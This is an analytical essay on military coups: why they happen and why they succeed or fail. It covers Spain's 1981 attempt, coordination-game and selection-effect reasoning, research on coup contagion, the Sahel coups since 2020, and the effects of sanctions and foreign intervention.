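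Approval of military intervention in principle is also a weak predictor of where coups will happen. More than half of respondents in Guinea and Mali, which have had recent coups, accepted intervention, but so did more than half in Togo, Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire, where soldiers have not taken power in the current wave. Citizens also cannot enforce the condition that soldiers leave afterwards.

### Polarization

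A society is polarized when it divides into camps that each see the other's rule as a threat. This can happen without protests, and protests can also unite people who otherwise disagree. The 2011 protests against Mubarak brought Islamists and their secular opponents together, but by 2013 the two camps were marching against each other.

In a polarized country, people may stop defending elections they expect to lose. Williamson cites evidence that the Brotherhood's victories made opponents of political Islam more doubtful that democracy suited Egypt, especially in places such as Cairo where those opponents had expected to do well. The share of Egyptians who strongly supported the military's right to intervene in politics rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2011 and 2014. Along with polarization, crime and a failing economy reduced support for democracy.

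Polarization gives officers a large group of civilians who will welcome a coup, but also another group who will resist it. Egypt's army could count on one camp's support and then used extreme violence against the other. The same division might have deterred an army less willing to kill.

The cross-national evidence linking polarization to coups is much thinner than the evidence on protest. Most of the support comes from single-country studies, which usually measure attitudes to democracy or the military rather than coup attempts. Neither forecasting model ranked polarization among its leading predictors, perhaps only because their data captured it poorly. Brazil was bitterly polarized in 2023 and had no military coup.

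Tunisia was polarized too, but its elected governments outlasted Egypt's by eight years. Williamson suggests that Egypt's democracy might also have survived if its army had not had a history of intervening in politics. Tunisian democracy faltered in 2021 because the president seized extra powers and the army went along with him. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* quotes a Tunisian general as saying that refusing would itself have been "intervention into the political arena". Polarization may therefore weaken democracy, while the army's traditions affect whether the threat comes from soldiers or from the president.

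### When protest can bring in the army

Officers must learn something new from the protest, usually that the ruler has lost people who used to support or at least tolerate him. They must also know that their fellow officers have learned it. This happens most clearly when large crowds gather in the capital and are reported freely.

The ruler must depend on the army to restore order, and its officers are the people who could overthrow him. If the police can contain the protest alone, or if it ends within a day, the army does not yet have to act.

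The officers also need enough civilians to accept them after the coup, at least until the officers control the state. Civilians are more likely to accept a coup if they see no lawful way to remove the ruler soon, or fear that the other camp will never give up power.

Finally, the army must be able to act together, and its officers must see removing a ruler as an option. Civilians can ask for a coup, but officers decide whether to attempt one and what to do with power once they have it.

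## Spain 1981: why coup attempts succeed or fail

The officers who attacked Spain's parliament on 23 February 1981 tried to win the army over only after they had acted, and they failed within a day. Egypt's generals, by contrast, had the army behind them before they removed the president.

Less than four years before the coup attempt, Spain had held its first free elections since the 1930s. The dictator Francisco Franco had chosen Juan Carlos to succeed him, but after Franco died in 1975 the new king backed a transition to democracy. Some officers never accepted the transition. They were also angry about the Basque separatist group ETA, which killed 93 people in 1980 and preferred to target soldiers and police.

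### A night of telephone calls

The fullest English account is *The 1981 coup d'état and trial in Spain*, by the historian Charles Powell (2019; not the Powell who co-wrote the coup list). General Alfonso Armada, a former head of the royal household, wanted to lead a coalition government. He let General Jaime Milans del Bosch, who commanded the Valencia military region, believe that the king wanted something done. Under the plan, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarized police force, would seize parliament. Milans would take control of Valencia, and the Brunete Armoured Division, the army's best-equipped unit, would occupy Madrid.

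Around 320 civil guards arrived at parliament at 6:23 p.m. About half burst in and took the cabinet and all 350 deputies hostage. The police outside mistook this for an anti-terrorist operation and did nothing. Tejero shouted that he was acting in the name of the king. At 6:45 Milans declared an emergency in Valencia and put tanks on the streets, pending "instructions from His Majesty the King".

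The plan first went wrong at the Brunete division. A general had come to lead it into Madrid and claimed that the king fully supported the uprising. The division's commander had doubts, so he telephoned the palace and asked for Armada. He was told that Armada was neither there nor expected. The units preparing to advance then stood down.

The king and his aides spent the evening telephoning commanders. Rebel troops held the television headquarters until after 9 p.m., and no camera crew reached the palace until 11:35. At half past midnight Armada entered parliament and offered Tejero a flight abroad if he let the deputies vote for a coalition government with Armada as prime minister. The coalition would include Socialists and Communists, so Tejero threw Armada out. At 1:15 a.m. television broadcast the king's statement that he had ordered all civilian and military authorities to defend the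 constitutional order. Milans gave up before dawn, after a telex from the king, and Tejero surrendered later that morning.

### Seven commanders who had not decided

Eleven regional commanders controlled all of the army's units. That evening Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the commander in Madrid, wrote down where he thought each stood. *La VII Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23F* (Muñoz Bolaños) reproduces his note, in which he sorted them roughly as follows.

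| Position | Regional commanders |
|---|---|
| Loyal | Madrid, Burgos, Granada |
| In revolt | Valencia |
| Waiting for others | Seville, Barcelona, Zaragoza, La Coruña, Balearic Islands |
| Doubtful | Valladolid, Canary Islands |

Several of these commanders were waiting to see what the others would do. Quintana Lacaci thought that Barcelona would join the coup if Zaragoza did, but the commander in Zaragoza kept telephoning him to ask what Madrid was going to do. La Coruña would follow Burgos. The commander in the Canary Islands wavered until he learned that Armada wanted to be prime minister, then asked why it should be Armada and not another soldier. Quintana Lacaci thought the commander was suggesting himself.

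The note is one man's impression, and a commander who said he was waiting may have already decided. But the king's memoirs give a similar picture. According to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026), the king wrote that half of the commanders favoured joining the coup but would not go against him. This claim rests on his word, because the 153 documents that Spain declassified in February 2026 contain no transcripts of his calls.

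Historians disagree about how much credit the king deserves for the coup's failure. Quintana Lacaci later told the defence minister that he had stopped the coup because the king ordered him to, and that he would have stormed parliament if the king had ordered that instead. Muñoz Bolaños argues that a split in the army was decisive, because officers who sympathized with the coup held back to avoid fighting their colleagues. In Valladolid, the regional commander wanted to join, but his subordinates opposed him. In another article, Muñoz Bolaños credits the army's chief of staff, José Gabeiras, with keeping many regional commands from mobilizing for the plotters.

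These explanations are compatible. The plotters had claimed to act for the king, so commanders learned from his refusal both what their duty was and what other commanders would probably do. Most commanders had heard from the palace before the broadcast, and the armoured division had already stood down. The broadcast probably did not change their minds, but it ended uncertainty for everyone else, including the junior officers and soldiers whom any remaining rebel would have needed.

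### Battles, elections and coordination games

In *Seizing Power*, Singh compares three explanations for why some coups succeed. If a coup is like a battle, the side with more firepower wins. If it is like an election, officers join the side they prefer, so the more popular side wins. Singh argues that it is usually a coordination game, in which officers try to join the side they expect other officers to join. Most care who governs, but they care more about avoiding a fight within the army and not ending up on the losing side.

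The table shows a simple version with invented numbers. Commander A would like the coup to succeed and commander B would like it to fail. Each has to choose a side without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the coup | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| A backs the government | −10, −10 | 1, 2 |

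An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. This game has two equilibria in which both commanders make a definite choice. If both back the coup, B would prefer that both back the government, but switching alone would mean fighting A and would reduce B's payoff from 1 to −10. If both back the government, A is in the same position. The commanders' preferences therefore cannot determine which outcome occurs, and either outcome will last once both expect it.

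Suppose B thinks that A will back the coup with probability *q*. Joining the coup is better for B if

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−10) > *q* × (−10) + (1 − *q*) × 2,

which means that *q* must be above 12/23, or about 52 percent. The same calculation for A, who wants the coup to succeed, gives about 48 percent. The two commanders have opposite preferences, but they would make the same choice in almost every situation. If a split cost them nothing (a payoff of 0 instead of −10), the thresholds would be 67 and 33 percent, and their preferences would matter much more. The more officers fear fighting each other, the more a coup depends on expectations.

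Plotters often seize a radio or television station early because a broadcast, like a mass protest, is public and so helps officers coordinate. If the broadcast convinces officers that the coup has already won, they will join it, and their support will make it succeed. The government can also use a broadcast to rally officers against the coup, as Juan Carlos did.

The other two theories fit Spain less well. The theory that coups are like battles does not easily explain why a telephone call stopped the Brunete division, which could have taken Madrid by force. The two sides also never fought each other, although the plotters were prepared for violence. Euronews (2026) reports that the declassified documents include instructions to "shoot to kill" after a warning shot. If coups were like elections, more than one regional commander should have joined, since up to half of them favoured the coup.

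### Singh's evidence

Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He classifies coups by whether top commanders, middle-ranking officers or the lower ranks attempted them. Attempts by the lower ranks were strongly associated with failure. Similarly, in a separate dataset from Albrecht and colleagues, elite officers succeeded much more often than combat officers.

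Coordination can explain this pattern. Generals can call a meeting, find out what their colleagues think and send orders through the normal chain of command. A colonel has troops but cannot summon the generals, so he has to seize a visible target and announce that the coup has succeeded. Sergeants usually have to mutiny before they control any troops.

Low rank is a handicap but does not rule out success. The book's case studies include seven events in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, three of them led from the bottom of the military hierarchy. Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings failed in his first coup attempt in May 1979, but soldiers freed him, and he took power that June and again in 1981.

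The interviews help explain why coups usually cause few deaths. Officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause or to start a firefight with others in their own army. This supports the assumption that a split is the worst outcome for most officers. But these are participants' own explanations, and soldiers who changed sides have a reason to say they wanted to save lives.

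The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raises several objections to Singh's theory in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized the state broadcaster and still failed. Singh responds to such cases by arguing that the message must also be convincing. He argues that Hugo Chávez's attempt in Venezuela had wide support but failed because the plotters' message was garbled. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can judge a message without knowing whether the coup succeeded.

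Rabinowitz also suggests that legitimacy may come before coordination, because plotters cannot make a convincing case against a government that soldiers support. In Ghana in 1967, plotters created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting, but loyal middle-ranking officers then arrested them. Singh considers the plotters' messaging a near success, while Rabinowitz thinks loyalty defeated it. Spain can also be read either way. Juan Carlos could coordinate the army partly because many officers already believed they owed him obedience, and the same broadcast from a less respected head of state might have had less effect.

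### Why predictors of attempts can fail to predict success

Plotters rarely attempt a coup that looks hopeless, so researchers can compare successful and failed coups only among attempts that somebody thought worth making. This selection can hide the effect of any factor that plotters consider when deciding whether to act.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups of officers want to stage a coup in countries without a presidential guard, and another 100 in countries with one. Without a guard, 40 groups have a 70 percent chance of success and the rest have a 20 percent chance. With a guard, only 10 groups have a 70 percent chance. If groups attempt a coup only when their chance of success is at least 60 percent, there will be 40 attempts without guards, of which 28 succeed on average, and 10 attempts with guards, of which 7 succeed on average. The success rate is 70 percent in both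 cases. A researcher who looked only at attempts would conclude that guards make no difference, although they reduced the number of successful coups by three quarters.

Selection also complicates the results on rank, as it does those on coups during mass uprisings. Senior officers may succeed more often partly because they can sound out their colleagues and drop a plan that lacks support, while a sergeant cannot safely ask enough people to find out.

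*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) argues that plotters probably require at least a 50 percent chance of success, and notes that 49.9 percent of attempts since 1950 have succeeded. But if all plotters judged their odds correctly and never acted on less than 50 percent, the success rate would be above 50 percent, because some attempts would have very good odds. Many plotters must therefore accept worse odds or overestimate their chances. In Venezuela, for example, all 13 recorded attempts failed. Zhu allows for both irrational plotters and those who act to save themselves. Overconfident plotters are also the most likely to act. Milans, who thought he had the king's support, was probably overconfident.

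One way to account for selection is to model coup attempts and their outcomes together, as Jonathan Powell did when he studied military budgets. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, he also expected rival armed forces to make plots harder to organize. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, cites the earlier article as evidence that such forces make soldiers less able to attempt a coup.

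De Bruin found instead that rival forces made coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent. Differences in what plotters know could explain part of this disagreement. If plotters know that a rival force will resist, they will not try, which reduces the number of attempts. If they wrongly expect it to stand aside, they will try and fail, which lowers the success rate.

Statistical models cannot fully solve this problem. To separate the two stages reliably, researchers need a factor that affects whether people attempt a coup but not whether they succeed. Such factors are hard to find because plotters consider everything they think will affect the outcome. A personal grievance might qualify if researchers had data on it.

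Poverty, slow growth and professional complaints may therefore help predict coup attempts but do little to predict whether they succeed. The outcome depends more on the plotters' rank, who controls communications and what undecided officers expect. Many of these factors become visible only after an attempt has begun, so they are of little use for forecasting.

### When a coup depends on what others expect

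Expectations decide a coup when many people each control part of the force, none of them can win alone, and they fear a split more than they dislike either side. If one unit could defeat all the others, its commander would not need to persuade them, and the coup would be more like a battle.

One side must also be able to send a signal that everyone receives and believes. People with formal authority have an advantage in doing this because others already expect their orders to be obeyed.

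Even full formal authority does not guarantee obedience. Milans was the lawful commander of the Valencia region, yet the colonel commanding a nearby air base refused to join him and threatened to send jets against his tanks. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and they still failed. A commander trying to seize power needs many people to carry out orders and many more to do nothing, as the police outside Spain's parliament did.

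## The Sahel since 2020: contagion, shared conditions and foreign reaction

Between August 2020 and November 2025, soldiers seized power 11 times in nine African countries, most of them in or near the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The United Nations secretary-general spoke of an epidemic, and Ghana's president called the coups a contagion. Coup contagion is the claim that a coup in one country makes a coup in another more likely. Officers may watch what happens to plotters in other countries, much as Spain's regional commanders watched one another before choosing a side in the 1981 coup attempt.

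### The coups and attempts

| Date | Country | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2020 | Mali | Colonels removed the elected president after months of protest | Success |
| 20 April 2021 | Chad | Generals installed the son of a president killed in battle | Success |
| 24 May 2021 | Mali | The colonel who led the 2020 coup removed the interim president | Success |
| 5 September 2021 | Guinea | Special forces removed a president who had changed the constitution to stay in office | Success |
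| 25 October 2021 | Sudan | The army chief dissolved a joint civilian and military government | Success |
| 24 January 2022 | Burkina Faso | Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba removed the elected president | Success |
| 30 September 2022 | Burkina Faso | Captain Ibrahim Traoré removed Damiba | Success |
| 26 July 2023 | Niger | The commander of the presidential guard removed the elected president | Success |
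| 26 November 2025 | Guinea-Bissau | Officers took power before the election results came out | Success |
| 7 December 2025 | Benin | Soldiers announced a takeover on television | Failure |
| 29 August 2026 | Niger | Front-line soldiers attacked the military government | Failure |

The other two of the 11 successful coups were in Gabon in 2023 and Madagascar in 2025. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) also describes failed attempts in Niger and Sudan in 2021 and in Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe in 2022. Opposition politicians in São Tomé accused the government of inventing the attempt there.

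Two of the successes are hard to classify. In Chad, President Idriss Déby was already dead, and the generals bypassed the head of parliament, who should have succeeded him. In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló announced his own overthrow. *Guinea-Bissau, not Benin, the real test of the efficacy of ECOWAS's response* (Dersso, 2025) says that Embaló orchestrated it because he had lost the election, which would make it a self-coup. Embaló denies this. *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the military rulers began to purge Embaló's associates in October 2026, after he announced that he would run for president again. The rulers may have been his accomplices and later turned on him, or never have worked for him at all.

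Several of these coups grew directly out of earlier ones. In Mali, the interim president dropped two members of the 2020 junta from his cabinet, and soldiers arrested him within hours. In Burkina Faso, Damiba had justified his coup by the government's failure against jihadist insurgents, but they carried out about 620 attacks in his first hundred days. Traoré, who overthrew him, complained that soldiers were "dying like flies" while their commanders never changed their methods.

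Niger followed the same course more slowly. When General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023, he too blamed the government for failing to stop the insurgents. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Ben Hammou writes that security then worsened while Tchiani extended his rule to at least 2030. Soldiers at one garrison mutinied in 2025 over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who came to negotiate. Many of the soldiers who attacked the government in August 2026 had served in the areas where the army's losses were heaviest.

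### Copying, common shocks and similar countries

Coups can cluster for at least three reasons. Plotters may copy a coup abroad. A common shock, such as a rise in food prices, may weaken several governments at once. Or the countries may be alike in ways that put each at high risk, so that some of their coups fall close together by chance.

The last explanation can produce patterns that look like contagion even when plotters have no contact with each other. If coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a Latin American coup is ten times as likely as a European one to be followed soon by another in the same region, even if no officer hears about events abroad.

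Chance can also produce a striking cluster. Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, counts nine attempts worldwide in the year to February 2022, against an average of 3.7 a year over the previous three decades. If coups occur independently at a constant rate of 3.7 a year, the probability of exactly *k* attempts in a year is

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−3.7) × 3.7^*k* / *k*!

Adding up the probabilities for nine or more gives about 1.4 percent for any one year, but over 30 years the chance of at least one such year is about one in three. The chance is higher still if the twelve-month period can start in any month, as Singh's did.

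Chance explains the whole period less well. Chin and Kirkpatrick count eight successful coups in Africa in the 2000s and ten in the 2010s, or about one a year. From 2020 to 2025 there were nearly two a year. Something probably made coups more likely, but it was not necessarily plotters copying earlier coups.

### Nearly 1.2 million models

Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, tried to separate copying from the other explanations. They used Powell and Thyne's list for 1950 to 2010 and asked whether successful coups abroad predicted an attempt at home. In simplified form, their model is

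coup risk = *a* × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …) + region + year + other controls

Each *c* is the number of recent successful coups in another country, and each *w* is the influence the researcher assigns to that country. In the regional test, *w* is the same for every country in the region and zero for the rest. If coups are contagious, *a* should be positive. The region term accounts for lasting differences in coup risk between regions, and the year term accounts for worldwide changes over time.

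Miller and colleagues used extreme bounds analysis, as Gassebner and colleagues did for the causes of coups in general. They varied the controls and the period within which a coup counted as recent, from one year to ten. They ran 196,608 models for regional contagion alone, and nearly 1.2 million in total after repeating the analysis for neighbouring countries, military allies, countries with a common language, and influence weighted by distance or trade.

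Only 2.1 percent of the models gave a positive and statistically significant result. If foreign coups had no effect, chance alone would produce such a result in about 2.5 percent of models at the usual threshold. The average regional effect was slightly negative, and it was not significant in any decade or region. Trade was a partial exception, with about one in six models positive and significant.

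Earlier studies disagreed about whether coups are contagious, according to Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious*. In 1975, Li and Thompson found contagion worldwide, and Lutz and Lunde found it in Africa, but Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán found that coups in Latin America made coups in neighbouring countries less likely. Li and Thompson used no control variables, so they could have mistaken a coup-prone region or period for contagion.

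Miller and colleagues applied the same method to seven other kinds of event. They found that protests and transitions to democracy spread within regions, and that strikes spread between neighbouring countries. Revolutions spread only between neighbours. Miller and colleagues argue that ordinary citizens have more to learn from abroad than officers do. Protesters need to discover tactics that work and find a moment when many strangers will act together. Officers already know how to use force, and a small group can meet in private. Officers also learn little from a foreign coup about whether their own colleagues would join them, which decided the outcome in Spain.

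Protest could still link coups in different countries. If protest spreads across a region and raises the risk of a coup in each country it reaches, coups will cluster even if plotters don't copy one another.

Rulers also watch coups abroad, and their precautions could hide any encouragement those coups give to plotters. Miller and colleagues found that coups in a region were followed by small increases in the number of separate military organizations. When they looked only at countries that had not recently changed this number, they still found no contagion. This kind of coup-proofing therefore probably doesn't explain the lack of contagion, but rulers can also purge officers or raise their pay, which this test doesn't rule out.

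### The best case for copying

In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, published in December 2025, Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell argue that plotters learn from foreign coups but wait until the rewards look worth the risk. Their main example is Egypt's Free Officers, the nationalist movement that overthrew the king in 1952. Officers elsewhere became interested in imitating them only as Nasser's prestige grew, especially after the Suez Crisis of 1956. The first successful imitation came in Iraq in 1958, and others followed in Yemen, Libya and Sudan between 1962 and 1969. Governments in Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered similar plots in time to stop them.

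Ben Hammou and Powell suggest that statistical studies miss such cases because they usually look for a second coup within one to three years. This objection applies less to Miller and colleagues, whose longest window was ten years. But their models weight every successful coup in a region equally, so they could miss the effect of one famous coup by averaging it with dozens that nobody wanted to imitate.

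The Free Officers show that plotters can borrow a name, a programme and a style from abroad. It is harder to show that Iraq's officers would not have acted without a foreign example, since they had their own reasons to overthrow the monarchy.

The evidence for contagion in the recent wave is circumstantial. Damiba studied at the same military school in Paris as Mamady Doumbouya, who seized power in Guinea four months before Damiba did so in Burkina Faso. Chin and Kirkpatrick think Damiba may have drawn inspiration from Doumbouya, but they know of no communication between the two men about the coup. Singh interviewed West African officers who had plotted coups in earlier years. They knew about coups abroad but said these had not affected their decisions.

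Ben Hammou and Powell's more plausible claim is about what happens after a coup. An officer in Burkina Faso can work out how to surround a palace without Guinea's example, but he may learn from it that crowds will cheer and foreign governments will do little. In terms of the earlier formula, a coup abroad would then affect *B*, the expected value of success, more than *p*, the chance of success.

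### What the affected countries had in common

Most countries in the wave had already had a recent coup attempt. Chin and Kirkpatrick count 33 countries worldwide that had an attempt in the 15 years before 2020. Seven of them (21 percent) had another between 2020 and 2022, compared with two of the other 162 countries (about 1 percent), Myanmar and São Tomé. As in Bolivia, part of this gap may come from lasting conditions rather than from the earlier attempts.

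These countries were also poor. Average income per head was about $2,750 in the African countries that had coup attempts, about $5,400 in other African countries and about $36,900 in the rest of the world. No country above $6,000 had an attempt in those three years, while nearly 15 percent of those below it did. Singh adds that most of the governments were neither full democracies nor strict autocracies.

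Such conditions explain where coups happened better than when they happened. Most of these countries were just as poor in 2018, when Chin and Kirkpatrick record no coup attempts anywhere in Africa. A common shock could explain the timing. Chin and Kirkpatrick found little sign that the pandemic, which in 2020 caused Africa's worst recession in half a century, directly triggered any of the coups, although it may have contributed indirectly.

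Insurgency is a more plausible cause of coups in part of the region. Violence was clearly rising before the coup attempts in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. It was absent in Guinea and Guinea-Bissau and had fallen from its peak in Sudan. Singh objects that violence in the Sahel peaked in 2015, yet the region had only one attempt between then and mid-2020. Chin and Kirkpatrick reply that a long war can wear down an army's loyalty before it produces a coup. Events in Niger since 2023 support this argument, because soldiers there rebelled over a war that their generals had promised to win.

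Some researchers blame foreign military training for coups. Guinea's special forces left an exercise with American troops and drove to the capital to seize the president. Calin Trenkov-Wermuth and Alexander Noyes argue in the Journal of Democracy's *How the United States Is Raising the Risk of African Coups* that American counterterrorism strategy raises the risk in West Africa, where elite units have led several attempts. Singh is sceptical because the United States trained 2.4 million foreign soldiers between 1999 and 2016, so some later coup leaders would have been among them even if training had no effect. An early study linked two American training programmes to coups, but later research on a wider range of programmes did not support the link. Training could still matter by making one small unit much stronger than the rest of the army, which a count of trainees would not show.

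### Why Senegal and Ghana had no coup

Senegal borders Mali, Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, which had four successful coups between them. Ghana borders Burkina Faso, which had two. If coups spread easily between neighbours, Senegal and Ghana should have been in danger.

Senegal and Ghana may have avoided coups because they lacked conditions that the affected countries shared. Senegal has never had a successful coup, and Ghana's last one was in 1981. Both also have competitive elections, and in 2024 voters in each country removed the governing party. Opponents of the government therefore had less need of the army, as in the Latin American countries that escaped repeated coups.

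This explanation fits the facts, but two countries are too few to test it. Both could also have avoided a coup by luck, despite years of high risk. Even among the 33 countries with a recent coup attempt, nearly four fifths had none between 2020 and 2022.

### How sanctions could deter a coup

Foreign governments can respond to a coup by refusing to recognize the new rulers, cutting aid, closing borders or freezing assets. If plotters expect these responses, *B* is lower. The colonel in the earlier example valued ruling at 100, failure at −200 and his ordinary career at 10, so he needed a 70 percent chance of success. If sanctions would halve the value of ruling to 50, he would need a chance of 210/250, or 84 percent.

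Sanctions do less to deter someone who is already in danger. If the colonel expects to be arrested, so that doing nothing is worth −80, the same sanctions raise his threshold only from 40 to 48 percent. With a 60 percent chance of success, he will attempt the coup with or without the sanctions.

Since the end of the Cold War, several international organizations have adopted rules, often called democracy clauses, that let them suspend a member after a coup. The Organization of American States did so in the early 1990s. The African Union's founding act of 2000 prohibits unconstitutional changes of government. Chin and Kirkpatrick cite Wobig (2015) on the spread of such norms. Since the mid-1980s, American law has barred many kinds of aid to governments that take power from an elected leader in a military coup.

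Western governments and associated international organizations criticized fewer than 30 percent of coups between 1975 and 1989, but every coup between 2005 and 2009. Coup attempts also fell, from about nine a year during the Cold War to 3.7 afterwards. Singh cites statistical research that attributes part of this fall to the threat of sanctions, especially from a major power, an ally or a trading partner. The size of that effect is hard to estimate because the superpowers also stopped sponsoring coups and many countries became more democratic in the same years.

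### Why plotters may not fear them

Sanctions deter only if plotters expect them, and governments apply them inconsistently. The United States did not formally classify Egypt's 2013 takeover or Chad's in 2021 as a coup, because both countries were important partners. The African Union suspended most of the countries in the recent wave but not Chad. Suspension does a government little harm, since membership brings mainly diplomatic benefits. The African Union also forbids coup leaders to stand in later elections, but the leaders of Chad and Gabon stood and were not punished. *Coup d'état continues to surge* (Dersso and Shewadeg, 2025) argues that the African Union and regional organizations have inadvertently made coups worthwhile again.

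New rulers can also find other patrons. After Egypt's coup, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pledged $12 billion within a week. When the United States and the World Bank suspended aid to Sudan in 2021, the Emirates offered investments worth $6 billion. Mali's rulers replaced French troops with mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group.

Mali also shows how sanctions can hurt those who impose them. In January 2022 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc, punished the junta for proposing to delay elections for years. It froze Mali's state assets at the regional central bank, closed borders and banned much trade with the country. Guinea, which was also under a junta, refused to enforce the embargo, as did Mauritania. Meat prices rose in two member states, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. Mali's rulers persuaded many citizens that foreigners were to blame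 for their hardship. ECOWAS lifted the sanctions in July after the junta promised to hold a presidential election in February 2024, but the junta did not hold it.

Impunity does not seem to be enough by itself to cause a rise in coups. The juntas in Thailand and Myanmar kept power, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations does not punish coups, yet Chin and Kirkpatrick see no similar resurgence in Asia. Weak sanctions probably matter most where officers already have other reasons to act.

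### Elections after coups

Foreign pressure may affect what coup leaders do with power more than whether they take it. A coup can be over in hours, but a new government needs money and recognition for years. Goemans and Marinov (2011) studied more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001 in *Electoral Reversals*. Most successful coup leaders before 1990 stayed in power, but 74 percent of successful coups after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years. Countries that depended more on Western aid were more likely to hold competitive elections, but only after the Cold War, when Western governments began to demand them.

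Their model explains why anyone would seize power only to give it up. A coup succeeds with probability *α*. Its leader can then try to keep power, which works with probability *β* and is worth 1, or hold an election, which produces policies worth *t*ₘ to him. Failure at either stage is worth nothing, and the existing government's policies are worth *t*ₛ. He attempts a coup if

*α* × (the larger of *β* and *t*ₘ) > *t*ₛ.

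Suppose, with invented numbers, that *α* is 0.6, *β* is 0.8, *t*ₘ is 0.5 and *t*ₛ is 0.4. A coup is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is more than *t*ₛ, so he attempts it and tries to keep power. If foreign pressure cuts *β* to 0.3, he would do better to hold an election after seizing power. The coup is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is less than *t*ₛ, so he doesn't attempt it. But if he dislikes the government so much that *t*ₛ is only 0.2, he still seizes power and then calls an election. Pressure therefore prevents some coups and shortens the rule that follows others.

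In the recent wave, by contrast, most of the new rulers promised elections, often under threat of sanctions, and then delayed them or ran in them. Doumbouya said in 2022 that nobody in Guinea's interim government would stand, but he ran in the December 2025 election. Guinea-Bissau's generals promised a vote within a year, then postponed it indefinitely. Goemans and Marinov's data end in 2001, before coup leaders had so many alternatives to Western aid. In the model, *β* has risen again.

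### How foreign reactions affect a new regime

Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, argue that negative reactions from other governments, international organizations or the country's own citizens shorten a coup leader's time in power. They find tentative evidence that reactions from states mattered most during the Cold War and reactions from international organizations did afterwards.

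Condemnation may also lead a coup leader to use repression to survive, Thyne and Hitch argue in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, whereas a leader whom democracies support has a reason to call elections and keep that support. If both arguments are right, condemnation may bring a regime down sooner but make it harsher while it lasts. Support may bring elections sooner, but it may also show other officers that they can gain from a coup.

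Foreign pressure had a limited effect in Sudan. After the October 2021 coup, the United States withdrew 700 million dollars in aid, and tens of thousands of Sudanese protested. A month later the army chief reinstated the civilian prime minister he had deposed. The protests continued, and the prime minister resigned in January 2022, leaving the army in control. Foreign pressure and protest together won the reinstatement, but it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

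### Three foreign responses

Foreign troops can affect the outcome more directly by lowering *p*. Foreign governments responded very differently to the coups and attempts in Niger and Benin.

| | Niger, July 2023 | Benin, December 2025 | Niger, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler under threat | Elected president | Elected president | Military ruler |
| Foreign response | Sanctions and a threat of force | Military help within hours | Russian ground and air support |
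| Local troops still resisting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ruler survived | No | Yes | Yes |

In 2023 ECOWAS imposed sanctions on Niger and gave Tchiani a week to reinstate Bazoum or face possible military action, but it never sent troops. By then the presidential guard held Bazoum, and the army's command had endorsed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between soldiers. An invading force would have had to fight the whole army. The juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso also sided with Tchiani. DW quotes Beverly Ochieng, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thinks a faster response could have defused the coup and that the standoff delayed decisions. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the organization and formed their own alliance, as MIR Online's *The Coup Belt* describes, so ECOWAS also lost much of its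 influence over them.

In Benin, soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri seized the national broadcaster early on 7 December 2025 and announced that they had dissolved the state's institutions. Loyal troops, including the presidential guard, resisted. A Nigerian-led ECOWAS force attacked the plotters, according to The Soufan Center's *Putschists in West Africa* (2025), and France helped with intelligence and logistics. The government regained full control within a day.

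ECOWAS had not acted so forcefully two weeks earlier in Guinea-Bissau, which Dersso calls the real test of the bloc's policy. Benin's president could ask for help and had troops fighting for him, while Guinea-Bissau's president had announced his own removal. ECOWAS had sent more than 600 soldiers to Guinea-Bissau in 2022 to discourage coups, but officers took power there three years later.

In August 2026 Tchiani himself was in danger. Mutineers took hostages at the air base in Niger's capital, and others tried to enter the presidential palace, where the guard pushed them back. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), the mutineers at the base outnumbered the guardsmen sent to retake it. The mutineers held out for hours until Russia's Africa Corps joined the fight from the ground and the air. The corps has only 200 to 300 personnel in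 the country, but its local headquarters is at the same airport. Russia's ambassador called the intervention decisive. He had an obvious reason to say so, but a diplomatic source quoted by Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, also said that the guard had retaken the base with Russian help.

These cases suggest that a small foreign force can save a ruler if it acts while local troops are still fighting for him. Once the army has accepted a coup, even a large bloc of states may be unable to reverse it. However, the comparison may exaggerate what foreign troops can do, because governments prefer to intervene where they expect to win, and loyal soldiers might have defeated the attempt in Benin without help.

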